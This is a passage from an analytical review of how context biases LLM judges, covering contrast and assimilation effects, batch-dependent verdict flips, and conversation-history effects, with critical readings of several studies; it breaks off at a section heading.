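Positive numbers mean contrast. Half a point is a large difference on a four-grade scale. For the flea query, with eight earlier passages and eight targets, GPT-3.5 gave the targets an average score of 1.84 after irrelevant passages and 0.61 after highly relevant ones.

Llama 2 70B is the exception. With four earlier passages, it showed contrast for four targets and no significant difference for eight. With eight of each, the overall effect reversed slightly, but this only just reached significance (p = 0.049), so on its own it might be chance. Although the average shift in that condition was near zero, some individual queries shifted more. The model scored the targets significantly higher after highly relevant passages for five queries and significantly lower for two. Chen and colleagues suggest that anchoring may explain the reversal, though they say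 this still needs testing. They cite an experiment by Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz in which human assessors tended to give a document a higher grade if the first one had been highly relevant.

The p-values deserve some caution more generally. One query had only 15 passages with a grade of 2, so 20 trials with eight targets each reused the same passages many times. A test that counts every score as a separate observation will make the result look more certain than it is. This hardly affects the contrast in the two GPT models, because it appeared for at least eight of the ten queries in every condition.

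Taken literally, range-frequency theory predicts a far larger effect than GPT-4o showed. In a batch of four 3s followed by four 2s, the 2s sit at the bottom of the range and share the lowest ranks, so with *w* at 0.5 they should get a judgement of 0.11, or about 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 3. After four 0s, the 2s sit at the top and should get about 2.7. GPT-4o's average scores for the 2s were 1.1 and 1.7, a gap about a quarter as large. The prompt defined every grade in words, from 0 for a passage that has nothing to do with the query to 3 for one that is dedicated to it and contains the exact answer. Those definitions probably kept the scores from moving further, but the experiment had no condition without them.

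It also had no condition in which the model scored the targets alone, so it isn't clear whether the good passages lowered the scores, the bad ones raised them, or both. Humans had graded every target 2, and when four passages came before four targets, all four models scored closer to that grade after irrelevant passages. An evaluator who checked only agreement with human grades might well conclude that starting each batch with irrelevant passages improves the judge.

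All the earlier passages also came before any of the targets, so the models may have reacted mainly to the last few passages or to the scores they had just written down. Range-frequency theory, by contrast, is about the set as a whole, regardless of order. The results are also dated, since the newest of the four models is from the first half of 2024.

### Can a personality prompt remove the effect?

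Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), a team that overlapped with the previous one, studied the problem again with more queries, somewhat newer open models and a proposed remedy. Psychologists have linked some personality traits, such as openness to experience, to lower susceptibility to priming, so the team told the judge to behave like a person who scored high or low on one of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. With a default that had no personality instruction, this made eleven versions of each judge. The judges were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5, and the passages came from 49 queries in two later editions of the same collection.

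The procedure was similar to the previous one, with ten trials per query. The targets had a human grade of 1 or 2, and each grade was tested with four combinations of batch lengths, for eight configurations in total. For each configuration, Chen and colleagues measured priming as the absolute difference between the targets' average scores after good passages and after bad ones. They then counted the configurations in which each personality produced a smaller difference than the default.

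With Llama 3 70B, high agreeableness, high openness and low conscientiousness each beat the default in all eight. With GPT-3.5, low neuroticism did best, beating the default in six, and high agreeableness beat it in none. Across all three judges, low conscientiousness and low neuroticism did best, with 18 of 24.

These counts are weak evidence for the remedy. If the personality instructions only added noise, each personality should still beat the default about half the time, and the ten together did so in 136 of 240 comparisons. The counts are also not independent, because all ten personalities were compared with the same default. If the default happened to do badly in a configuration, they would all tend to look good. With Llama 3 8B, they beat the default in 60 of 80 comparisons, so perhaps almost any additional instruction helped that model, whatever trait it described. It is also unclear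 why a careless judge would resist the influence of earlier passages better than a careful one.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not check whether the scores were accurate, which is a more basic problem. A judge that gave every passage a 2 would show no priming but would be useless. An instruction could reduce the difference in the same way, by making a model's scores less sensitive to the passages.

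The experiment also isn't a replication on newer models, though it may look like one. It measures an absolute difference, which can't be negative, so random variation alone pushes it above zero, and contrast and assimilation of the same size look identical. The paper reports only how often a personality beat the default, so readers can't tell how strongly the Llama 3 models reacted to earlier passages, or in which direction. Llama 2 70B changed direction with the length of the batch, so the sign would have been worth reporting.

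### What happens when a model sees all the outcomes together

More recent models show another effect of comparison, on a task that has nothing to do with documents. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how they would feel about winning or losing sums between £0.20 and £12. The scale ran from −50 for very unhappy to +50 for very happy. Marks and Vollberg take the answers as a record of how a model converts outcomes into ratings, and not as evidence that it feels anything. They fitted the ratings with the curve

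rating = *β* × amount^*ρ*

where *β* is the rating of £1 and *ρ* describes the shape. When *ρ* is 1, the rating grows in proportion to the amount. When it is close to 0, the amount barely matters.

When the nine chat models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, their *ρ* values were all between 0.01 and 0.37. GPT-4o mini rated a win of 20p almost as highly as a win of £12. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 also rated the outcomes with their earlier answers included in each prompt and, in another condition, rated a list of all 40 wins and losses in one response. For wins, Kimi's *ρ* rose from 0.20 with separate prompts to 0.56 with its earlier answers included and 0.96 with the full list. GPT-5 nano's rose from 0.16 to 0.34 to 0.98. A version of the task about rising and falling share prices produced the same pattern.

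So the models seem to have had little basis for scoring a single amount, and to have become much more sensitive to size once they had others to compare it with. On Kimi's fitted curves, the score for a £2 win falls from about 21 alone to 9 in the list, while the score for a £12 win rises from 30 to 50. People behave similarly when an attribute is hard to judge alone.

Range-frequency theory can account for this shape, but only if the ratings depend almost entirely on the range rule. A £2 win lies 14/24 of the way from the worst outcome, a £12 loss, to the best, a £12 win, so the range rule alone would give it a rating of 8 on the scale from −50 to +50. It ranks 30th from the bottom out of 40, because half of the sums in the list were £2 or less, so the frequency rule alone would give it 24. Weighting the two rules equally would give it 16. Kimi rated it 9, close to the range rule's 8.

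The experiment does not rule out a more mundane explanation. The scale has fixed ends, so a model that sees the whole list can assign 50 to the largest win and rate the others in proportion, without changing its estimate of how good a £2 win is. Marks and Vollberg mention scales without fixed ends as future work. They also note that the joint condition changed the answer format to a bare numbered list, which may itself encourage a model to spread its ratings out. In that condition, GPT-5 nano sometimes repeated the amount as its rating, which produces a perfectly straight line without any comparison between items, but removing the suspicious answers did not change the overall conclusions.

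The condition where the model could see earlier answers is better evidence that it compares outcomes, because it still rated them one at a time. But the prompts in that condition were longer, and the results varied widely between runs of the same model. Some runs produced nearly straight lines, while others produced something close to a step, with one rating for almost all wins and another for almost all losses.

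Marks and Vollberg did not vary the composition of the list, so their results do not directly test contrast. They do show that comparison need not move every score away from the average. The outcomes in the list average zero. When Kimi rated them together instead of alone, its rating of a £2 win moved toward zero and its rating of a £12 win moved away from zero. An evaluator who compared only the isolated and joint scores would see what looks like assimilation for small wins and contrast for large ones, although one process produced both.

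### When to expect contrast and when assimilation

The two mechanisms can operate in the same judge, and how they combine depends on what the judge reports. Suppose uncertainty first pulls every item a quarter of the way toward the average. In the set 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9, the judge's impressions become 1.75, 2.5, 3.25, 4, 4.75 and 7.75. The item worth 5 is still halfway between the ends and fifth in rank, so its judgement under Parducci's formula remains 0.65. Because the pull shrinks the whole set evenly, it doesn't change relative ratings. A judge who rates purely by comparison should therefore show contrast even if its underlying estimates are badly compressed, but a judge who reports a quantity in a fixed unit, such as centimetres or seconds, should show the compression.

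This suggests that contrast is more likely with labelled categories, especially vague ones like "poor" and "excellent", and assimilation is more likely with noisy estimates of a quantity. The evidence for this in people is reasonably good, since category ratings and reproductions of simple stimuli tend to move in opposite directions. For language models, it is an inference from two experiments. Chen, Liu and colleagues found contrast with graded labels, and Ma and colleagues found signs of a pull toward earlier items with lengths and distances. But the experiments also used different models, items and prompts, so the difference in direction may have another cause.

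Judges should contrast items more strongly with the ends of the set when those extremes are easy to see. Parducci's experiments support this for people, who gave the range rule more weight when their attention was drawn to the endpoints. Kimi's ratings of the list of wins and losses fit this idea too, but nobody has yet shown that adding one extreme item to such a list shifts a model's ratings of all the others.

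Showing items together probably favours contrast as well, because the judge can compare them directly. This is the least certain of the three conditions, because seeing the other items also gives a judge an average to move scores toward, and Llama 2 70B stopped showing contrast overall as the batch grew longer.

Most scores in AI evaluation fall somewhere between a label and a quantity. Unless the rubric ties each number to something definite, a judge may well treat a harm rating from 0 to 10 as eleven labels rather than a measurement. If this account is right, one judge could produce both effects on the same set of answers. When the surrounding answers are full of factual errors, the judge should report more errors in a mediocre answer if asked to count them, but give it a better grade if asked to rate its accuracy from "very poor" to "excellent".

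## What happens when a model grades many items in one prompt

Evaluators put many items in one prompt mainly to save money. A grading prompt contains instructions, a scale and often some worked examples, and an evaluator who sends items one at a time pays for that text every time. If the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each item takes 100, grading an item alone uses 1,100 input tokens. In a batch of 25, which includes the instructions only once, that falls to 140 per item. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, give the example of a social scientist who wants to code 100,000 texts on four variables. With one text and one variable per prompt, this takes 400,000 calls. With 25 texts and all four variables per prompt, it takes 4,000, and the estimated cost with a mid-priced model falls from about $337 to under $50.

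Nothing in an ordinary language model keeps the items in such a prompt apart. The model writes its answer from left to right, and every token depends on all the text before it. If *x* stands for the texts of all the items and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the verdicts, then

P(all verdicts) = P(*y*₁ given *x*) × P(*y*₂ given *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ given *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

When the model grades the twelfth of 25 items, its input contains the other 24 items and the eleven verdicts it has already written. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar call the influence of the other items the text channel and the influence of the earlier verdicts the verdict channel. They follow individual verdicts from batch to batch to see how much the two channels matter.

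### How often a new batch changes the decision

Xie and Alanwar tested models on three tasks, with 2,000 items each. The models rated the harm in social-media comments on a five-level scale, graded pupils' short science answers as incorrect, partial or correct, and predicted customers' star ratings from the text of their reviews. A cut-off turned each rating into a yes-or-no decision. A comment counted as harmful at level 2 (insults or harassment aimed at a person) or above, an answer passed if the model graded it correct, and a review counted as positive at four stars or more. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters did all three tasks: two Qwen3 models, Gemma-4, Granite and GLM-4. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters later did the harm and grading tasks.

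Each model graded all 2,000 items alone, then graded them three more times in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into 80 batches each time. To see how much trivial prompt changes matter, Xie and Alanwar also renamed the item labels, reworded the instruction, and reran the same prompts one at a time.

An item's context consists of its slot in the prompt, its neighbouring items, and the order of those neighbours. If *Y*(*c*) is the level that an item gets in context *c*, a separable grader has *Y*(*c*) = *Y*(*c*′) for every item and every pair of contexts. If an item passes in a share *p* of its possible contexts, two independent random batches disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For example, an item that passes in 90% of batches flips 18% of the time. The expected flip rate is the average of these probabilities across items, so apart from rounding noise it is zero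 only if every item gets the same decision in every context.

| Task and models | Decisions changed by a new random batch | Decisions changed by the most disruptive trivial change |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and grading, 4–9 billion parameters | 11–22% | 4.2–8.4% |
| Harm and grading, 14–32 billion parameters | 6–15% | 1.8–5.5% |
| Star ratings, 4–9 billion parameters | 2.9–3.9% | 1.3–2.2% |

The prompt for short answers told the models that "Each answer is graded on its own." Evidently the instruction did not make it so.

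Star ratings are the exception because the task is easy. AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive item above a negative one, was 0.96 for stars and between 0.72 and 0.83 for the other tasks. A new batch still changed the written rating of 16 to 21% of the reviews, but most of these changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the cut-off. Before the main runs, Xie and Alanwar set a minimum amount by which the effect of new batches had to exceed the effect of the trivial changes. All five models met this minimum in grading, but none did in star ratings, so they claim a general effect only for judgements with real ambiguity.

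Grading items separately only when the model seems unsure doesn't fully avoid the problem, because its confident decisions can change too. On harm and grading, the model changed its decision on 14 to 38% of the items it was unsure about when it graded them alone, and on 6 to 21% of the items it was sure about. Smaller batches help only a little. With five items per prompt, 9 to 16% of decisions differed from those the model made on isolated items, compared with 12 to 23% with fifty.

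### Order, slot and membership

A new random partition changes an item's slot, its neighbours and their order all at once. To separate these, Xie and Alanwar built altered versions of each partition that changed only some of them. The results for two of the ten combinations of model and task look like this:

| What changes for the item | Qwen3-4B, harm | Granite, grading |
|---|---|---|
| The order of its neighbours | 9.3% | 14.9% |
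| The order of its neighbours and its own slot | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| Its neighbours and their order | 12.4% | 20.4% |
| All three | 13.1% | 21.9% |

For Qwen3-4B, changing everything flips 13.1% of decisions, and reordering the whole batch flips 12.3%. The 0.8-point difference, or 6% of the flips, is the main effect of which items share the prompt. The main effect of an item's slot is 0.7 points, the difference between 13.1% and 12.4%. Most of the rest comes from the order of the neighbouring items and from the interaction between slot and neighbours, where the effect of a slot depends on which items are around it.

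Flip rates depend on how many items lie near the cut-off, so Xie and Alanwar also repeated the split on a hidden continuous score that they assumed each item has. They assumed that these scores follow a bell curve and that the decision is positive when the score exceeds the cut-off. The latent dissimilarity *D* between two contexts is one minus the correlation between the items' hidden scores in each. It equals the share of the variance in hidden scores that comes from whatever differs between the contexts. Between two random partitions, *D* was 0.06 to 0.24 on harm and grading. The order of the neighbours accounted for 42% to 69% of *D*, and the slot for 9% to 32%.

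The effect of membership was harder to estimate. The measure they had chosen in advance put it at 0.22 to 0.44, but gave a fifth of the weight to the first of the 25 slots, where items are least sensitive to reordering. With the correct weights, the result barely met or barely missed the standard they had set, depending on how they estimated the effect of order. In a more precise follow-up experiment, for which they had set no standard, the five smaller models graded every batch of two partitions in nine different orders. Membership's main effect was 0.11 to 0.22 of the latent dissimilarity, and was clearly above zero in all ten combinations of model and partition.

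Much of what the study attributes to order may come from particular neighbours in particular places. The main effect of membership is what remains after averaging over all orders and slots, so it doesn't capture all the influence of the neighbours' content. Suppose a model compares each answer only with the one just before it. Reordering the batch would then change an answer's verdict by putting a different answer before it, and the analysis would count most of that effect as order. If all the neighbours were identical, reordering them could have no effect.

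### Why small shifts flip many decisions

With the threshold at the median of the hidden scores, the share of decisions that flip between two contexts is

flip rate = arccos(1 − *D*) / π ≈ √(2*D*) / π when *D* is small.

If the context contributes 1% of the variance, 4.5% of decisions flip, and if it contributes 10%, 14.4% flip. The flip rate grows roughly with the square root of the context's share of the variance. This is because a decision flips when the context moves an item's score by more than its distance from the threshold, and the typical shift is a standard deviation, which is the square root of a variance.

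Under the same kind of model, by contrast, the loss of AUROC from a noisy context is roughly proportional to *D* itself. If the context contributes 10% of the variance among items with the same human label, an AUROC of 0.80 would fall only to about 0.79, while around 14% of the decisions near the middle of each group would flip. This is why AUROC barely changes in experiments where one decision in seven does. On the harm task, the larger models even had AUROCs up to 0.057 higher in batches, because they had given so many comments the same rating when grading them one at a time that ties lowered AUROC. New batches still changed 8.4 to 14.6% of these models' harm decisions.

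An evaluator can grade the same batch in several orders and take the majority verdict, which should average out the influence of order and slot but not the effect of which items are in the batch. For the five smaller models, majority votes over nine orders took nine times as much grading and still left 52 to 60% of the flips between two partitions. Averaging scores over nine orders divides the variance from order and slot by nine, but would divide the flips only by about three, because flips scale with the square root of the variance. A majority vote does worse than an average because it ignores how close each score was to the threshold.

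Taking a majority vote over different batches also averages out the effect of which items share a batch, but it does not recover the verdict a model gives when it grades an item alone. On the harm and grading tasks, a single random batch disagreed with isolated grading on 10.9 to 19.8% of items, and the majority over fifteen random batches still disagreed on 8.4 to 17.8%. The disagreement was therefore not just random variation around the isolated verdicts. Part of it came from a general change in strictness, which Xie and Alanwar removed by adjusting the cut-off until batches gave as many positive decisions as isolated grading. After that adjustment, the majority still disagreed on 7.9 to 13.5% of items.

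### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

Xie and Alanwar tested whether a model's verdict on an item depends on its earlier verdicts in the batch or on the texts of the neighbouring items, and found that both matter to a similar degree. They stopped the model just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item in the middle or at the end of a batch, edited the text up to that point, and read off the probabilities of the possible verdicts. On harm and grading, swapping in the earlier verdicts from a different batch changed 7 to 23% of decisions. Swapping in the neighbours' texts from the other batch while keeping the original verdicts changed 9 to 26%.

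Swapping the texts and the verdicts together changed 9 to 22% of decisions, less than the sum of the two separate effects. One reason is that swapping only one of them pairs verdicts with the wrong texts, and such mismatches tended to make the model less certain. The separate figures may therefore overstate each effect in a normal batch. The first slot allows a check without any editing because no verdicts come before it. Reordering the other items still changed 4.0% of decisions there, compared with 9.9 to 11.8% in the other slots tested.

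The content of the earlier verdicts also mattered. When Xie and Alanwar lowered each earlier verdict by one level, 8 to 54% of decisions changed, depending on the model and task. When they instead used the verdicts the model gave the same neighbours in isolation, only 2 to 12% changed. These figures count changes in either direction, so they don't show whether a run of low verdicts makes the next verdict lower or higher.

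### Why other studies find batching safe or useful

Pipal and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets that trained people had labelled, putting up to 1,000 tweets in each prompt. Six of the eight lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy in batches of up to 100. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points at any batch size, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches. They consider batches of 25 to 100 safe for most current models because the added error is smaller than the disagreement between human coders.

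This doesn't contradict *Judged in Company*, because Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets only once and measured only accuracy. When models answered yes or no to whether a tweet was relevant, every non-OpenAI model stayed above 83% accuracy, even in the largest batches. But two runs that are each 83% accurate can disagree on up to 34% of the tweets. Such disagreement may not matter to a researcher measuring how often people complain about content moderation, as long as the errors cancel out, but it does matter to someone whose comment a platform removes.

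However, batching can change the overall share of comments a model flags. In a sample of English comments, Gemma-4 flagged 58% of those that targeted people by race when it graded them individually and 35% when it graded them in batches. GLM-4 flagged 49% of the same comments individually and 55% in batches. A researcher comparing how much abuse different groups receive might reach different conclusions depending on the model and whether it graded in batches.

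Pipal and colleagues also found that several models got better at sorting tweets by topic as batches grew, perhaps because the models could use the other tweets to judge where one category ends and the next begins. If so, the mix of tweets in each batch improved the models' classifications.

*Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger benefit from batching, but only when the model scores every item many times. The researchers had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro rate how relevant passages were to a search query, and averaged the scores over up to fifteen calls. They measured GPT-4o's ranking quality on a collection of legal documents with nDCG@10, which rewards putting the most relevant passages near the top of the first ten. With one call per passage, scoring passages one at a time reached 44.9%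 and scoring them in batches reached 43.8%. With fifteen calls, one-at-a-time scoring rose only to 46.8%, while batched scoring rose to 51.3%. The researchers think that shuffled batches make the model's errors more varied, so averaging cancels more of them.

Their improvement therefore depends on the same instability that *Judged in Company* treats as a problem. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) goes further and defines a passage's relevance as a probability over the batches in which it might appear. In its experiments, ranking methods that average over those batches do better when the number of calls is fixed. This approach makes sense for a search engine, which needs a good order and can treat relevance as partly relative, but less sense for an exam, because whether a pupil's answer passes should not depend on the other answers.

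A model can also rank passages well but make unstable decisions about which ones to keep. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) trained five models to score passages in batches of 20, and all five came within 0.010 of each other on nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality. The study then applied a fixed cut-off to the scores, as a system does when it selects documents to pass on. When the same candidates were reordered, the sets of passages above the cut-off overlapped by only 0.66 for the least stable model and 0.84 for the most stable, where 1 would mean identical sets. Reordering a long list also changed which passages shared a batch, so these figures combine the effects of passage order and batch membership.

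### Larger and commercial models

None of these studies reports how often decisions flip in a flagship commercial model from 2026. Pipal and colleagues used several recent commercial models, but mostly cheaper ones, and measured only accuracy. Korikov and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a flagship in 2024, but studied its scores and rankings, not decisions at a fixed cut-off.

The closest evidence comes from the literature screening by Hida and colleagues. Batching changed 5.6 to 26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions across the five reviews and 1.3 to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. Some of GPT-5-mini's changes may be due to chance. Hida and colleagues say they used the least random setting, but Pipal and colleagues say OpenAI fixes GPT-5-mini at a more random one. When GPT-5-mini judged studies one at a time, just adding a sentence about the share of relevant studies changed up to 6.3% of its decisions.

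Xie and Alanwar also tested a closed moderation model on Chinese comments. Batches of 16 changed 9.2% and 10.7% of its decisions on two test sets, while rerunning the same batches changed 1.7% and 1.5%. The model reads the whole batch and then answers separately for each comment, so its earlier verdicts could not have caused the changes.

Using a larger model seems to reduce the effects of batching less than the effects of trivial prompt changes. In the Qwen3 family, renaming the labels on isolated items changed 24.2% of harm decisions for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 3.2% at 4 billion and 1.1% at 8 billion. Batching changed 24.0%, 12.9% and 12.8%, respectively. In the later runs, a new batch changed 14.6% of Qwen3-32B's harm decisions, about as many as for Qwen3-8B. The larger Gemma-4 and GLM-4 models were more stable than their smaller versions, but one larger model per family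 is too few to establish a trend. Xie and Alanwar switched off extended reasoning in the Qwen3 models that offer it, so their results may not apply to models that reason about each item before giving a verdict.

### Do the scores move toward the batch's average?

*Judged in Company* does not test whether scores are pulled toward the batch average, because its batches are random. The average of 24 random neighbours varies about a fifth as much as individual items do. If a model moved every score a quarter of the way toward its neighbours' average, the neighbours would contribute about 0.5% of the variance in the scores, and by the formula above, a new random batch would flip about 3% of decisions. A pull of that size could not explain flip rates of 11 to 22%, but it could easily be present without being noticeable in them.

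Granite called 59% of the comments harmful when it graded them alone and 43% when it graded them in batches. When more than half of the comments are above the cut-off, the average score is usually above it too, so a pull toward the average would lift borderline comments over the cut-off and raise the share. Contrast, which pushes scores away from the average, would lower the share, but not below half if the scores are roughly symmetric. Granite therefore probably became more lenient in general. Gemma-4's share fell similarly, from 49% to 31%, while the shares for Qwen3-4B and GLM-4 hardly changed.

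In earlier work on the Chinese comments, Xie and Alanwar chose the neighbours, placing 144 borderline comments in batches with either benign or harmful ones. Verdicts again depended on the batch for the closed model and four of the five open ones, but the paper does not report which way they shifted.

Korikov and colleagues' experiment contains an indirect test. They divided 30 passages into three batches of ten in two ways. One method shuffled all 30 passages first. The other put the ten passages the search engine ranked highest in one batch, the next ten in another and the lowest ten in the third, then shuffled each batch. With ranked batches, a pull toward the batch's average should make it easier to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones, and contrast should make it harder. With one call per passage, the two methods separated relevant from irrelevant passages almost equally well,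 differing by less than half a point on average across the three models and three collections. Neither effect seems to have been strong in this experiment, unless the search engine's ranking was too poor to make the batches differ much.

Hida and colleagues found that batching made Llama include more studies in the four reviews with few relevant ones and fewer in the balanced review. These results point toward contrast, since a doubtful study was more likely to be included among mostly irrelevant studies and less likely among relevant ones, as in the threshold priming experiments. Their figures imply that batching changed 78 of Llama's 300 decisions in the balanced review from "include" to "exclude" and only two the other way. GPT-5-mini showed a weaker version of this pattern. It included 11.0 points fewer studies in the balanced review and 6.0 points more in one of the others, with almost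 no net change in the remaining three.

Telling Llama the true share of relevant studies did not help. In batches, that information changed none of its 6,642 decisions.

The reviews with few relevant studies are weaker evidence than they look, because random errors alone would produce the same increase in inclusions. When a model excludes most studies, most of its random errors will turn exclusions into inclusions. Noise cannot easily explain the balanced review, where 78 decisions changed in one direction and two in the other. But that review also differed from the others in topic and criteria, and Hida and colleagues tested only one arrangement of batches.

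## How earlier verdicts and scores shift later ones

When a model grades a batch, the verdicts it has already written affect the next one about as much as the neighbouring texts do. Earlier judgements can also reach a judge outside a batch, when an evaluator runs many items through one conversation, shows the score an item got in a previous round, or puts scored examples in the instructions. Whether earlier judgements pull a new score toward them or push it away seems to depend on what the judge sees and what kind of answer it has to give.

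### People follow the last stimulus but may reverse the last decision

When people reproduce the tilt of one striped pattern after another, their answers lean toward the tilt they saw just before. Fischer and Whitney (2014), in *Serial dependence in visual perception*, describe this pull toward recent stimuli, called serial dependence, as a way of using the fact that objects rarely change from one moment to the next. The effect is small. Higashi, Sugihara and Tanaka (2026), in *Serial Dependence Emerges from Optimizing Vision for Noise Robustness*, reanalysed a public dataset of 20 people and found a maximum pull of 1.75 degrees toward the previous tilt. The pulls toward the tilts two and three trials back were 0.25 and 0.16 degrees, and neither was clearly different from zero.

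Serial dependence also doesn't follow the assimilation formula with a constant weight. The pull is greatest when two successive tilts differ by about 15 degrees, and it disappears when they differ by about 30. With a constant weight, it would keep growing as the difference grew. If a judge of essays behaved this way, a slightly weaker essay would pull down the score of a good essay after it, but a dreadful one would hardly affect it.

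Higashi and colleagues also trained neural networks to remove noise from videos, without training them to imitate people or favour the past. The networks developed the same kind of pull, ranging from 0.51 degrees with the lightest training noise to 2.90 with the heaviest, and almost none without noise. This fits the Bayesian account. The close match with people, 1.81 degrees against 1.75, is weaker evidence because it occurs at only one of several noise levels.

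Judgements of quality can show the effect too. In their review, Manassi, Murai and Whitney (2023) list aesthetic ratings among the judgements reported to lean toward previous stimuli.

Decisions with two possible outcomes can shift away from the previous decision. In *Decision Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires were less likely to make a decision if they had just made the same one, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the cases. The researchers mainly blame the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak is due to end. A judge who has just granted two asylum claims may feel that a third in a row is unlikely. The researchers could not completely rule out contrast between successive cases, which would produce a similar pattern.

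This fits the earlier suggestion that estimates of a quantity tend toward assimilation and categorical judgements toward contrast. But the explanation for these decisions may be different, because a gambler's fallacy is a reaction to the run of earlier verdicts and doesn't require comparing the cases. To tell the two explanations apart in a language model, an experimenter would have to change the earlier verdicts while keeping the earlier items the same.

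### Histories full of "yes" or "no"

The largest experiment on conversation history is chutapp's *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), which Sid-Ali Temkit released on GitHub. Temkit asked twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, yes-or-no questions about 63 items: whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. The models judged each item alone and after a conversation containing 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements. These earlier judgements were about 90% "yes" in some conversations, about 90% "no" in others, and balanced in the rest. Ten repetitions of each condition produced 84,088 responses.

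Temkit wrote the histories in advance with correct verdicts, so a history full of "no" also contained mostly bad code, inappropriate comments or unhealthy meals. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the verdicts from the effect of the items.

chutapp's summary from April 2026, when the project covered eleven models, describes the result as "Assimilation, not contrast". After adding a twelfth model, Temkit still concluded that models shift toward the prevailing answer. The reported numbers point elsewhere.

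The bias score behind this conclusion is

bias score = P(prevailing answer, with history) − P(prevailing answer, without history).

A positive score means the model moved toward the answer that dominated the history. After histories full of "no", the average score was −0.113, so by the formula "no" became 11.3 percentage points less common and "yes" correspondingly more common. After histories full of "yes", the average was +0.053, so "yes" became 5.3 points more common. Temkit instead interprets negative scores as a push toward "no". The report of the results is inconsistent, since one chart labels negative scores as conforming to the history while another analysis treats positive scores that way.

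The average score for balanced histories was −0.101, but a balanced history has no prevailing answer, so it is less obvious what the score measures. On the code-review questions, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a probability of about 13% without any history, and its bias score after 50 balanced judgements was −0.30. A probability of 13% can't fall by 30 points, so the score must measure the change in the probability of "no". The same reasoning applies to Llama 3.2 3B, which gave "yes" a probability of 14% without any history and had a score of −0.45.

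The table shows all three averages as changes in "yes" responses. The last column shows the changes for the ambiguous items, using estimates from Temkit's regression.

| History | Reported average score | Change in "yes", all items | Change in "yes", ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points | +20.7 points |
| Balanced | −0.101 | +10.1 points | +16.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points | +3.9 points |

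Every kind of history made "yes" more common, and the increase was larger when the history contained more "no". The simplest description is a general shift toward "yes" combined with some contrast. The items in the histories may explain the contrast. A doubtful piece of code probably looks better after a series of bad ones, as the relevance passages did in the threshold priming experiments.

A separate test that doesn't use the bias score supports this reading. Temkit recorded the probability that GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B would begin their answers to the code-review questions with "yes". This probability rose after histories full of "yes" and also after histories full of "no", whether the histories contained 5 or 50 judgements.

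Temkit's later analysis finds that models conform to the history when it matches an item's correct answer and resist it when it doesn't. A general shift toward "yes" would produce much the same split, because Temkit coded "yes" as the correct answer for every ambiguous item. Additional "yes" answers on those items would count as conformity after a "yes" history and as resistance after a "no" history.

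An error in the scoring code could still change the result. chutapp's repository includes the individual yes-or-no answers, so counting the "yes" answers after each kind of history would show whether it does. Until someone publishes that count, AMEL shouldn't be used as evidence of assimilation.

### Uncertain items and longer histories

Some of AMEL's findings hold despite the confusion over direction. In 15.3% of the comparisons, the most common answer to an item differed with and without a history. The headline average of −0.054 understates the effect, because the positive score for "yes" histories partly cancels the other two. Expressed as changes in "yes", the three averages in the table come to 8.9 points.

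Models' answers changed more on items they were unsure about. Temkit measured uncertainty by how evenly the ten answers given without history split between "yes" and "no". The average bias score was −0.135 for the most evenly split items and −0.041 for items that got the same answer all ten times. This fits the prediction that context matters most when a judge's own evidence is weak.

Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the absolute size of the bias score, but noise may account for part of it. If a model says "yes" to an item half the time, two sets of ten answers will typically differ by around 22 points by chance. If it always gives the same answer, the two sets will not differ at all. So uncertain items would seem more biased even if the history had no effect.

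The bias score was almost the same after five earlier judgements as after fifty. Temkit takes this as evidence against gradual Bayesian updating, but it doesn't rule out an observer who combines each item with an expected average. Five judgements may be enough to roughly estimate that average, and another 45 with the same mix would not change the estimate much. History length did make a difference in at least one test. When the history grew from 5 to 50 judgements, Llama 3.2 3B's probability of beginning with "yes" rose by another 4 points if the history was mostly "no" and 13 points if it was mostly "yes".

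One experiment varied where in a conversation the one-sided judgements appear, but it may not show whether position matters, because those judgements may have had no effect in any position. Temkit placed five "no"-heavy turns at the start, at the end or throughout a history of fifty, with balanced judgements in the other turns, and got average scores of −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38. The same two models averaged about −0.375 on the same questions when all fifty turns were balanced.

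The general shift toward "yes" seems to come mostly from earlier evaluations rather than from earlier conversation of any kind. When Temkit replaced the fifty balanced judgements with factual questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the scores moved closer to zero, from −0.30 to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Both tests used only code review, where the effect was largest.

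### When the judge sees an earlier score

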